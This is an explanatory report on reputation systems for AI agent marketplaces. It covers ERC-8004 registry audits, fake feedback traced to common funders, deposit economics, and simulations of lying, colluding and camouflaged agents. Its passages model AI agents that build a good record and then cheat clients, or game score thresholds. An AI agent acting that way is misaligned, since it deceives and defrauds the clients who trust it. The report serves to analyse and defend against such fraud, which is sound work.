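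A transfer alone doesn't prove that an identity was sold. Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with the platform Nookplot had received 6,975 new identities and passed on 6,909 of them, apparently to distribute them to users. Renting an identity may involve no transfer, because the owner can keep the token and let someone else run the agent behind it.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an identity should link the operator, the service address, the model or software version, control of the wallet, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. A change to any of these could trigger a review. North could keep part of the old record after an approved sale, as it does when P replaces A's model, and suspend the agent after an unreported one. In a rental, the registered operator should remain liable and risk its own deposit. These measures don't resolve the sale of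 a whole company, where the legal name, keys and software can all stay the same while the people in charge change.

Most of these abuses leave signs in the data, but each sign also has an innocent explanation:

| Abuse | Sign in the data | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large fraud after good behaviour | sudden rise in job size or unfinished work | a growing business |
| Whitewashing | new agent resembles one that recently disappeared | two operators use the same supplier |
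| Easy-job selection | high score with few hard jobs | an honest specialist |
| Moving trust between contexts | many cheap jobs, then a bid for costly work of another kind | a new service |
| Unequal treatment | results differ sharply between groups of clients | the groups send different work |
| Sale or rental | new owner, service address or style of work | a takeover or software update |

A sign should therefore lead to a temporary limit or a closer check, and South should wait for evidence before imposing a penalty.

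### Why a better reputation can be more tempting

*Tempting the Agent* shows when a better reputation makes an agent less safe, even though the agent has more to lose. In its model, reputation has a level (how good the agent's ratings are) and a maturity (how much evidence supports them), both between 0 and 1. Demand, v, is the amount of business that clients entrust to the agent. It grows with both level and maturity, and a rise in level increases it more when maturity is high.

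Evidence from one real market supports this. *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017) found that ratings affected prices more once a seller had many reviews. Established sellers with high ratings charged 20% more than those with low ratings.

In each period, the agent either works honestly, choosing how much effort to make, or cheats once and restarts with a damaged reputation. Its immediate payoffs are:

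honest work: fv − aκv − cost of effort

cheating: (θ − κ)v − reset cost

Here f is the fee per dollar of business, θ is the share of the business a cheat can take, and κ is the deposit as a share of the business. Each dollar locked in a deposit costs the agent an amount a per period in lost opportunities. The agent adds its future income, discounted by a factor of β per period, to each payoff and chooses the larger total.

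The numerical baseline sets θ at 0.70, f at 0.06 and the reset cost at 0.05. Without a deposit, each extra dollar of business lets a cheat take 70 cents once, while an honest agent earns 6 cents every period. If β is 0.90, those fees are worth 0.06/(1 − 0.90), or 60 cents, so a better reputation adds more to the gain from cheating than to the value of honesty. If β is 0.95, the fees are worth $1.20, which exceeds the 70 cents, so a better reputation reduces the incentive to cheat.

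When reputation changes very slowly, the general condition for temptation to grow with reputation is

(θ − κ)(1 − β) + aκ > f.

This shows only whether the temptation to cheat rises or falls. To find when an agent gains more by cheating than by staying honest, the baseline sets demand to the square root of the product of level and maturity. With β at 0.90 and no deposit, the model's formula for the slowest case gives a demand threshold of about 0.45, above which the agent cheats. An agent with a level of 0.9 would therefore stay honest at a maturity of 0.2 (demand 0.42) but cheat at 0.3 (demand 0.52). Its score would be equally good in both cases, but the longer record would make it more dangerous.

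The full numerical solution almost matches this formula when reputation moves 0.1% of the way from its old value to the new evidence each period. The match gets worse as this rate rises towards 20%, and temptation may then rise with reputation for some agents and fall for others.

In the model, an agent that commits fraud either keeps its identity and receives one very bad rating, or has to restart. At an update rate of 10%, the bad rating lowers a level of 0.90 only to 0.81 and leaves most of the maturity intact, while a restart lowers both the level and the maturity to 0.01. In the numerical results, forcing a restart generally left fewer situations in which an agent gained by cheating. North should therefore cancel the record of an agent that has committed proven fraud, rather than just add a bad rating to its average.

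The model's parameters are illustrative, and it assumes that every fraud damages the agent's reputation, so its results don't cover audits whose flaws nobody discovers. The model also assumes that clients keep entrusting more business to agents with better records, even when those agents are about to cheat. Clients who understood the model would stop at the threshold, and a limit on job size enforces this for them.

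### How deposits burden honest agents

*Tempting the Agent* also gives a quick way to estimate a deposit. If the agent considers only today's payoff and effort costs nothing, the deposit that removes the gain at full demand is

(θ − f − reset cost) / (1 − a).

With the baseline values and a at 0.03, the deposit is about 61% of the business the agent handles. Counting future income makes it much smaller. With β at 0.90, the formula for the slowest case gives about 8%. That is probably too low for most markets, because this case assumes that an agent that restarts never recovers its reputation, and the deposit has to be larger the faster an agent can rebuild.

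A larger deposit isn't always better. A cheat loses each deposited dollar once, but an honest agent pays the cost of locking it up in every period. If a is 0.075 and β is 0.95, that cost adds up to 0.075/0.05, or $1.50 per deposited dollar. Raising the deposit can then make cheating relatively more attractive to a busy agent. In the slowest case, this never turns an honest agent into a cheat if locking up a dollar costs less than the fee on a dollar of business. The model doesn't determine what happens when the cost of the deposit consumes the whole fee.

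Deposits can also reduce the quality of honest work. They make extra business less profitable, so the agent has less reason to work hard for better ratings. In the model, a higher deposit never increases the best level of effort and may lower it. Effort also tends to fall as an agent's level rises, because further improvement brings in less new business, but it tends to rise with maturity.

South should therefore choose the smallest deposit that prevents fraud, and could pay interest on it. The burden would be much lighter at ordinary interest rates than in these examples, since few safe investments earn 3% a week or even a month. *Tempting the Agent* also suggests accepting assets with few other uses, which cost less to lock up but may be hard to sell when a victim needs compensation.

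Whoever holds the deposits could also steal them. If 500 operators each left $1,995 with South, it would hold nearly $1 million. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021) describes how the administrators of Evolution, then the largest market for illegal goods on the dark web, took their users' money and shut down the site. Evolution had been known for stability and professionalism, and traders took two or three days to start noticing the theft. Sellers who moved to another market also lost their ratings. South could avoid the temptation to steal by placing deposits with an independent custodian, and it could give operators signed copies of their records so that they can take their ratings elsewhere.

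### What separate dimensions stop and what they allow

Salehi-Abari and White tested scoring conduct and advice separately, as RAPS does, in simulated societies of 200 agents. In these societies, 20% of agents were malicious and 5% were "enticers", which dealt honestly with everyone but gave the malicious agents good ratings. When the other agents used one trust score for both conduct and advice, they kept connecting to malicious agents. Agents with a separate score for advice discovered that the enticers' ratings were misleading and had to break off far fewer connections.

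Keeping scores separate can also help a cheat by limiting the punishment. Suppose $60 of A's $100 weekly earnings comes from translation and $40 from audits. If fraud in an audit destroys only A's auditing score, P keeps the translation income and doesn't need a new identity. P loses 10 × $40 = $400 instead of $1,005, so the amount A can safely hold falls to $400. This is another reason to let proven dishonesty affect more than one score.

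An agent can also whitewash its record in one context without changing its name. If A had a poor record for "security-audit", P could relabel the same service "code-review", and A would start with a neutral score. North should assign the labels itself and carry over bad results when two contexts overlap.

Having several scores also lets an operator see where effort will be rewarded. If North measures turnaround on every job but completeness on only one in ten, P could make A's audits faster and less thorough. North could give the rare completeness checks more weight, choose which jobs to check at random, and set a minimum completeness score that speed can't offset.

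Finally, a new agent may get a separate beginner's allowance in each context. If South let an unproven agent hold $100 in each of ten contexts, a cheat could take $1,000 at once. A single limit across all contexts would prevent this, and South could still use the separate scores to decide which jobs A may do within that limit.

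## Testing a design and auditing a live system

Rules that work well separately can fail together. For example, a strict score requirement can stop a network from collecting the ratings its scoring formula needs. North can look for such failures in a simulation, where it knows which agents are dishonest. It won't know this after launch, so an auditor has to look for signs of trouble in the ratings, payments and accounts.

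### Simulating dishonest agents

Chard and colleagues tested Cairn's scoring formula on six kinds of simulated agent. In each interaction, one agent chooses another, gives it a task, sees whether it succeeded and submits a rating. Honest raters give 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.0 for a wrong one.

| Behaviour | Answers | Ratings of others |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | always correct | truthful |
| Faulty | correct with a fixed probability | truthful |
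| Persistent liar | always wrong | truthful |
| Slanderer | always wrong | 0.0 for everyone |
| Colluder | correct only for its own group | 1.0 inside the group, 0.0 outside |
| Camouflaged | correct at first, then always wrong | truthful |

In Chard and colleagues' simulation, the final scores of faulty agents differed from their true success rates by an average of 0.017 over 100 runs with different random seeds. A Cairn score can therefore forecast an agent's success rate as well as rank agents, but only with a lot of evidence. With the simulation's shrinkage constant of 5, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time needs about 118 undecayed ratings before its expected score comes within 0.017 of 0.80. Given Cairn's three-day half-life, it would need about 27 ratings a day to stay that close. Agent A has only two audits on North, so the result is little help in judging its auditing score.

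The formula detected 95% of camouflaged agents after they turned bad, and it detected the rest in longer runs. If clients prefer agents with better scores, a detected agent gets little work and its bad ratings fade. Clients then start using it again and the formula detects it again, but some clients' jobs fail each time.

Dishonest raters did little damage while they were a minority. As slanderers approached half of the raters, the formula began to flag nearly all the honest agents. Colluding groups also escaped detection once they were no longer a minority. Averaging makes this kind of failure unavoidable. An honest agent's mean is about 0.60 if 40% of its ratings are false zeros, and about 0.45 if 55% are. Because the mean depends on the share of false ratings rather than the number of people submitting them, one operator with enough fake clients can cause the failure alone.

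The simulated raters learned immediately whether a job had succeeded, but clients of security audits usually don't. The six behaviours also don't include returning under a new name or cheating only on large jobs, so the 95% detection rate is probably a best case for audits.

The simulated attackers also followed fixed strategies, whereas a real one could read Cairn's published formula and plan around it. Salehi-Abari and White grade a model's weaknesses by how much an attacker has to know:

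- low: the attack works only under some settings, and the attacker must know them
- medium: the attack works under any settings, but the attacker must know them
- high: the attack works even if the attacker doesn't know the settings.

Since many networks publish their settings, North should test against attackers who know its half-life and every threshold. With that knowledge, a camouflaged agent could keep its score just above the minimum that clients require, instead of failing every job.

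A simulation also needs a run with no reputation system. *A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces* (2019) reports losses to scams of 0.06% in a simulated "unhealthy" market without one. With a reputation system, losses were 1.28% when the default score was 0.1 and 0.48% when it was 0.5, although overall utility, a measure of benefit, rose slightly in both cases. A builder who compared only the two default scores would have chosen 0.5 without noticing that losses to scams were higher than with no reputation system.

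### Why a strict filter missed the liars

Chard and colleagues also varied how agents chose whom to hire. They measured detection with F1, which combines the share of flagged agents that are really liars (precision) and the share of liars that the system flags (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Rule for choosing an agent | F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| With probability proportional to its score | 0.94 |
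| Only agents with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2 | 0.07 |

If the strict filter never flagged an honest agent, an F1 of 0.07 means that it found only about 4% of the liars. It missed the rest because it had too little evidence. With a shrinkage constant of 5, one bad rating lowers a new agent's composite to 0.47, so the filter stops sending the agent work. The agent then gets no more ratings, and one rating is not enough to show that it is a liar.

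An honest agent that fails its first job is stuck in the same way. Decay moves its composite score back toward 0.5, but the score never quite gets there. The confidence rule also blocks the agent, because it needs two full-weight ratings to pass and can't earn them without work.

Random hiring isn't necessarily the best policy, because it catches liars by sending them clients. F1 measures detection but not the harm to clients before detection. A strict filter may protect current clients better but leave the network unable to distinguish a liar from an unlucky beginner. North could keep the filter for expensive audits and send low-rated agents a few small jobs whose results it can check. It should then report how many bad agents it found and how much clients lost before it found them.

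Agents searching for a tool can also miss warnings about it. Chard and colleagues took 894 descriptions of past tasks from Cairn's live records and checked whether a search returned the tool or data source the agent had used. It appeared in the top five results 65% of the time. The rate was 34% for entries with mostly negative ratings and 72% for the others, because reports of failure resemble a task description less than reports of success do. A client who finds no complaints in the search results therefore can't assume a tool is safe.

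### Choosing agents by reputation

An alternative to a strict filter is to give rarely used agents a bonus. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DRF*, do this for teams of language-model agents. The method, called an upper confidence bound, adds

√(2 × ln(all selections so far) / selections of this agent)

to an agent's selection score. After 100 selections, an agent that the system has chosen 50 times gets a bonus of 0.43, and one that it has chosen twice gets 2.15. Reputation runs only from 0 to 1, so the second agent will soon get another turn. This suits cheap tasks but would be reckless for a payment system's audit.

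Lou and colleagues built teams of 6, 12 and 18 agents, all running the model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers prompted some agents to perform badly, some moderately and some well. The weak agents also stood in for malicious ones. Agents rated each other's answers, and ratings from reputable agents counted more. The table gives the percentage of correct results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and on logic puzzles.

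| System | Programming, 6 agents | Programming, 18 agents | Logic, 6 agents | Logic, 18 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRF | 84.3 | 92.9 | 64.6 | 70.5 |
| DyLAN | 80.2 | 88.3 | 62.5 | 66.2 |
| Reflexion | 74.2 | 86.5 | 53.1 | 60.3 |
| CodeT | 64.5 | 65.8 | not tested | not tested |
| LLM-Debate | not tested | not tested | 59.4 | 63.4 |

DyLAN, the closest competitor, can stop using a weak agent during a task but can't exclude it from later ones. DRF beat it by two to five percentage points at a lower average cost, though Lou and colleagues assigned the agents' costs at random.

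The gain may come from reputation or from the many other differences between these systems. A cleaner baseline would have been DRF with agents chosen at random from the same team. The experiment also made bad agents easy to find, because their prompts told them to give mostly wrong answers. None of them first earned a good reputation and then abused it. DRF would be vulnerable to that, since it stops checking the reputation of agents that reach 0.9. If scores run from 0 to 1, an agent that starts at 0.5 and keeps scoring 0.9 would reach that threshold after 18 rounds.

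Builders should check the formulas printed by Lou and colleagues before copying them. After a poor result with score w, an agent's reputation r falls by 0.1 × w × r. Starting from a reputation of 0.5, an agent that scores 0.5 loses 0.025, while one that scores 0.1 loses 0.005. Lou and colleagues intended a larger penalty for worse work. The selection formula also adds an agent's cost instead of subtracting it, which would favour expensive agents. The code behind the experiment presumably differs from the printed formulas.

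### Whether reputation makes agents cooperate

DRF uses reputation to choose among agents whose behaviour is fixed. Reputation is also supposed to give agents a reason to behave better. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, using RepuNet, the system that Hu and colleagues accept as a success. Twenty agents running GPT-4o mini played three games. Half had instructions to put their own interests first, and the other half had instructions to be cooperative.

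The first game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. In the second, agents decided whether to join an energy-saving programme that was inconvenient for them but good for the community. In the third, an investor gave money to a trustee, the money doubled, and the trustee could keep or break a promise about sharing it.

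After each meeting, a RepuNet agent writes a description of its partner and scores the partner from −1 to 1. It can share its opinion with another agent, and it decides whether to stay connected to the partner. Ren and colleagues ran each game five times with the full system and with parts of it removed. The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds.

| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
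|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputation records | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

If all the agents played equally often, the selfish half must have cooperated at least 86% of the time in the first game to produce the 93% average. The system therefore seems to have changed the selfish agents' behaviour, not just helped cooperative agents find each other. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma also rose with two other models, from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

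These effects are large, but the wording of the prompts may explain part of them. RepuNet's prompts instruct agents to judge themselves and others partly by their "inclination to help and cooperate", while the control agents get no such instruction. Some agents may have cooperated because the prompt described cooperation as a good quality, rather than to avoid losing partners. A better control would keep the same prompts but show each agent randomly shuffled reputations. If cooperation stayed high, the wording would be responsible.

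Gossip added only two to four percentage points. About 90% of it was positive, so it resembled eBay's comments more than a warning system. Hu and colleagues point out that RepuNet had stable identities and no attackers. The experiment is good evidence that reputation can encourage cooperation in a closed group, but not that it would do so on an open network.

### Auditing ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a network of that kind, and its records are public. Each registered agent can link to a file describing its services. The reputation registry stores each piece of feedback as a number, with two optional tags for what the number measures and an optional link to evidence. The registry has no official score for an agent. To get a score, a client selects reviewers and tags, and the software returns the average of the matching records.

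Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and feedback record on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch to 13 May 2026, along with the linked files, transaction fees and related x402 payments. They left out the third registry, which is meant for independent checks, because they found no working version on those blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
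| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

The registrations alone were reason for caution. On Ethereum, 1% of owner accounts held 58.5% of the agents, and 53% of the agents never had a link to a description. Across the three blockchains, 49,187 agents used the same template describing an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent".

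Xiong and colleagues then asked whether the average feedback score could serve as a sign of trustworthiness. The registry failed all four of their tests, which checked whether the values were comparable, whether a few ratings could distort the average, whether feedback came from real interactions, and whether manipulation cost more than it could earn.

### Comparable values

Feedback values included ratings out of 5 and out of 100, yes-or-no answers and amounts of money. Of the 764 values above 100 on Base, 730 were revenue figures. All 957 values tagged "miner-vouch" were 1, and all 2,946 tagged "trade" were 0.

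An agent with a "yes" recorded as 1 and a perfect rating of 100 would average 50.5. Selecting a single tag doesn't always prevent this kind of mixing. The "review" ratings mixed two scales, as described earlier, and some reviewers used the yes-or-no tag "reachable" for values as high as 65.

Agents' average scores on one blockchain were not significantly correlated with their average scores on another. The correlation was 0.05 for the 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and 0.14 for the 28 agents on both Ethereum and Base.

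### Resistance to a few ratings

The registry accepts values as large as 10<sup>38</sup>, positive or negative, so one rating can move an average anywhere. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, an attacker can change the mean to t by submitting

(n + 1)t − nm.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would lower its mean to zero.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this trick, but short records would remain easy to change. An agent with two ratings and a mean of 85 needs only one rating of 100 to reach a mean of 90. On each blockchain, the typical agent that Xiong and colleagues tested needed one such rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

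### Evidence of a real interaction

The share of feedback that declared neither a payment nor a link to a task was 98.7% on Ethereum, 100% on BNB Smart Chain and 99.3% on Base. Reviewers might have hired the agents without saying so, so Xiong and colleagues also searched Base for the kind of payment that x402 uses. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had ever made one, to an agent or to anyone else, and these reviewers had written 5.1% of the feedback.

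The other reviewers could have used a free service, another currency or a different account. The test therefore shows that most feedback lacks support, but not that all of it is false. Even so, a client cannot tell an honest review without evidence from an invented one.

### The cost of changing a score

The typical agent needed one rating to cross the threshold of 90, so manipulation cost the fee for submitting one rating. The median fee was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. On Base, the typical agent with traceable income had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a fake rating.

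That ratio is only a rough guide to whether fraud is profitable. The $0.70 is all the income that Xiong and colleagues could trace to the agent, whereas an attacker gains only the extra business that a fake rating brings. They also couldn't trace payments that went through an escrow account or a wallet shared by several agents, so some agents earned more than they recorded. Still, a fee of a fraction of a cent would deter almost no attackers.

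South can run the same test on North. One more good audit would raise A's auditing mean to 0.80, South's break-even point. With the 5% commission suggested earlier, faking a $500 audit would cost P $25. That is thousands of times the cost on Base, but it could still be worthwhile if the fake audit wins A several contracts.

### Tracing reviewers to a common funder

To find out whether manipulation was happening, Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers whose accounts shared a source of money. A new blockchain account needs currency to pay fees, and someone has to send it. They identified the first sender for each reviewer, traced chains of such payments back to their origin, and grouped reviewers with the same origin. If one account funded reviewers on two blockchains, they put those reviewers in the same group. They did not count smart contracts as funders, because many unrelated people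 can receive money through the same contract.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Some agents still had feedback after Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged reviewers' ratings, so their scores could be recalculated. On Ethereum, the median agent in this group lost 11 points, which suggests that the flagged reviewers had been inflating scores. On BNB Smart Chain, the median agent gained 9.1 points. On Base, it gained only 0.2 points, so for most agents there the problem was a lack of independent feedback rather than a distorted average.

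Some of the largest groups behaved very suspiciously. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 records, about three-quarters of that blockchain's feedback, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70. On Ethereum, nine reviewers wrote 90 records about three agents, and 89% of the scores were 100.

But honest accounts can also share a funder. A cryptocurrency exchange may be the first to send money to thousands of unrelated customers. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts but describe no similar rule for exchanges' ordinary accounts. An employer may fund accounts for staff who form their own opinions, and a platform may pay its users' fees. The earlier Ethereum draft suggests that applications could pay the cost of leaving feedback. An honest monitoring service that checks thousands of agents would also look coordinated, because it would submit similar scores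 from a few accounts.

The feedback with payment evidence gives another reason for caution. On Base, the method flagged 713 of the 770 records that declared a payment, or 92.6%, the same share as for records with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that declared payments don't indicate genuine feedback, since the registry doesn't verify them. Yet they traced 668 of the 770 declarations to real payments into one marketplace's escrow account, so roughly 600 or more of the flagged records must refer to payments that took place. The study doesn't establish whether coordinated accounts bought jobs from each other or the method flagged real customers whose money came from one place.

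The method can also miss cheats. On Base, one operator funded 80 reviewers through a smart contract, so the rule about funders would not have grouped them. Each reviewer gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts then did nothing more. Xiong and colleagues found the operator only by tracing the transactions behind the contract.

The flagged shares are therefore estimates of possible coordination, not counts of proven fakes. North could measure the method's error rate by applying it to clients whose independence North has already checked. If the method grouped 30% of them together, deleting all flagged feedback would remove the reviews of many honest clients. Counting each group as one reviewer would be less harsh and would still reduce the weight of 20 coordinated accounts to that of one.

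### Who should filter the feedback

Ethereum's draft standard acknowledges that attackers can inflate an agent's reputation with fake identities, and it does not present the raw average as a reliable score. According to the draft, the registry makes feedback public in a common format, and other organisations are expected to build systems for deciding which reviewers to trust. The deployed software requires clients to name the reviewers whose feedback they want to average.

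This division of work is reasonable because a payment company and a hobbyist may want different filters. It also lets anyone audit the records, as Xiong and colleagues did. But a filter can't recover evidence that reviewers never submitted. If A had ten ratings with no link to a job, South could discard them or accept them unchecked, and neither choice would show how A performed.

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations. They have not built or tested the combination, and each part leaves a problem for the network to solve:

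| Recommendation | What it would improve | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Use one standard test for whether an agent is live, and hide those that fail | placeholders would not appear in searches | a live agent may do poor work |
| Give each tag a unit, a range and a direction, and define one tag for an overall rating | clients could compare values | reviewers may still apply the scale differently |
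| Use a median or trimmed average, and limit each reviewer's influence | one extreme value would not control a score | a few fakes can outnumber two honest ratings |
| Require a verified payment or task, or at least show how many ratings have one | invented reviews would be harder to submit | an operator can pay itself |
| Make influence cost more when more money depends on the score | cheap manipulation would stop paying | poorer clients may stay silent |
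| Group related reviewers by funder or verified identity, and cap each group | many accounts would not mean many votes | innocent reviewers may share a funder |

Limiting each reviewer's influence is an easy first step. On Base, one reviewer had submitted up to 1,181 ratings of a single agent. Verified payments are harder to introduce but matter more, because ratings of invented jobs are not evidence, however they are averaged.

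### Later measurements

Later work mostly agrees that the registries show little. In *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, published in September, Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026) found that a small number of accounts were responsible for much of the ownership and feedback, and that evidence of agents actually operating was also concentrated in a small group. They studied only Ethereum, where they describe early adoption as "registration-heavy but operationally shallow".

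*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, by OB-David, examined Ethereum data up to 9 June 2026 and found that more active agents tended to have higher adjusted reputations. OB-David cautions that the link is not strictly causal. Good agents may attract more business, but an operator who promotes an agent heavily could also produce both the activity and the ratings.

None of these studies covers the autumn of 2026. Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registrations in May, less than a third of the October total that Zhang and colleagues report. The newer agents may have better or worse feedback, so a client should repeat the tests on current records before relying on the May percentages.

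### What an auditor should request

An auditor of a private network can't download everything, as Xiong and colleagues did, and has to ask for the right figures. Before relying on North's scores, South could request these:

1. The accuracy of past forecasts, for each kind of work and for both short and long records. If North gave 100 audits a 90% chance of success, experts should later have judged between about 84 and 96 of them good.
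2. The share of ratings that North has matched to a paid job, and the share that an expert has checked.
3. The number of independent raters behind a typical agent's score in each kind of work, and the share of ratings that come from the largest group of related raters.
4. The cost of lifting a typical agent above the score that clients require, and the profit it could then make from one dishonest job.
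5. Agents' scores with suspected fake ratings included, capped and removed, along with the share of known independent clients that the filter wrongly flags.
6. The time between an agent turning bad and North restricting it, and the money clients lost in between.
7. The share of work that goes to newcomers and low-rated agents, and how many of them later qualify for better jobs.
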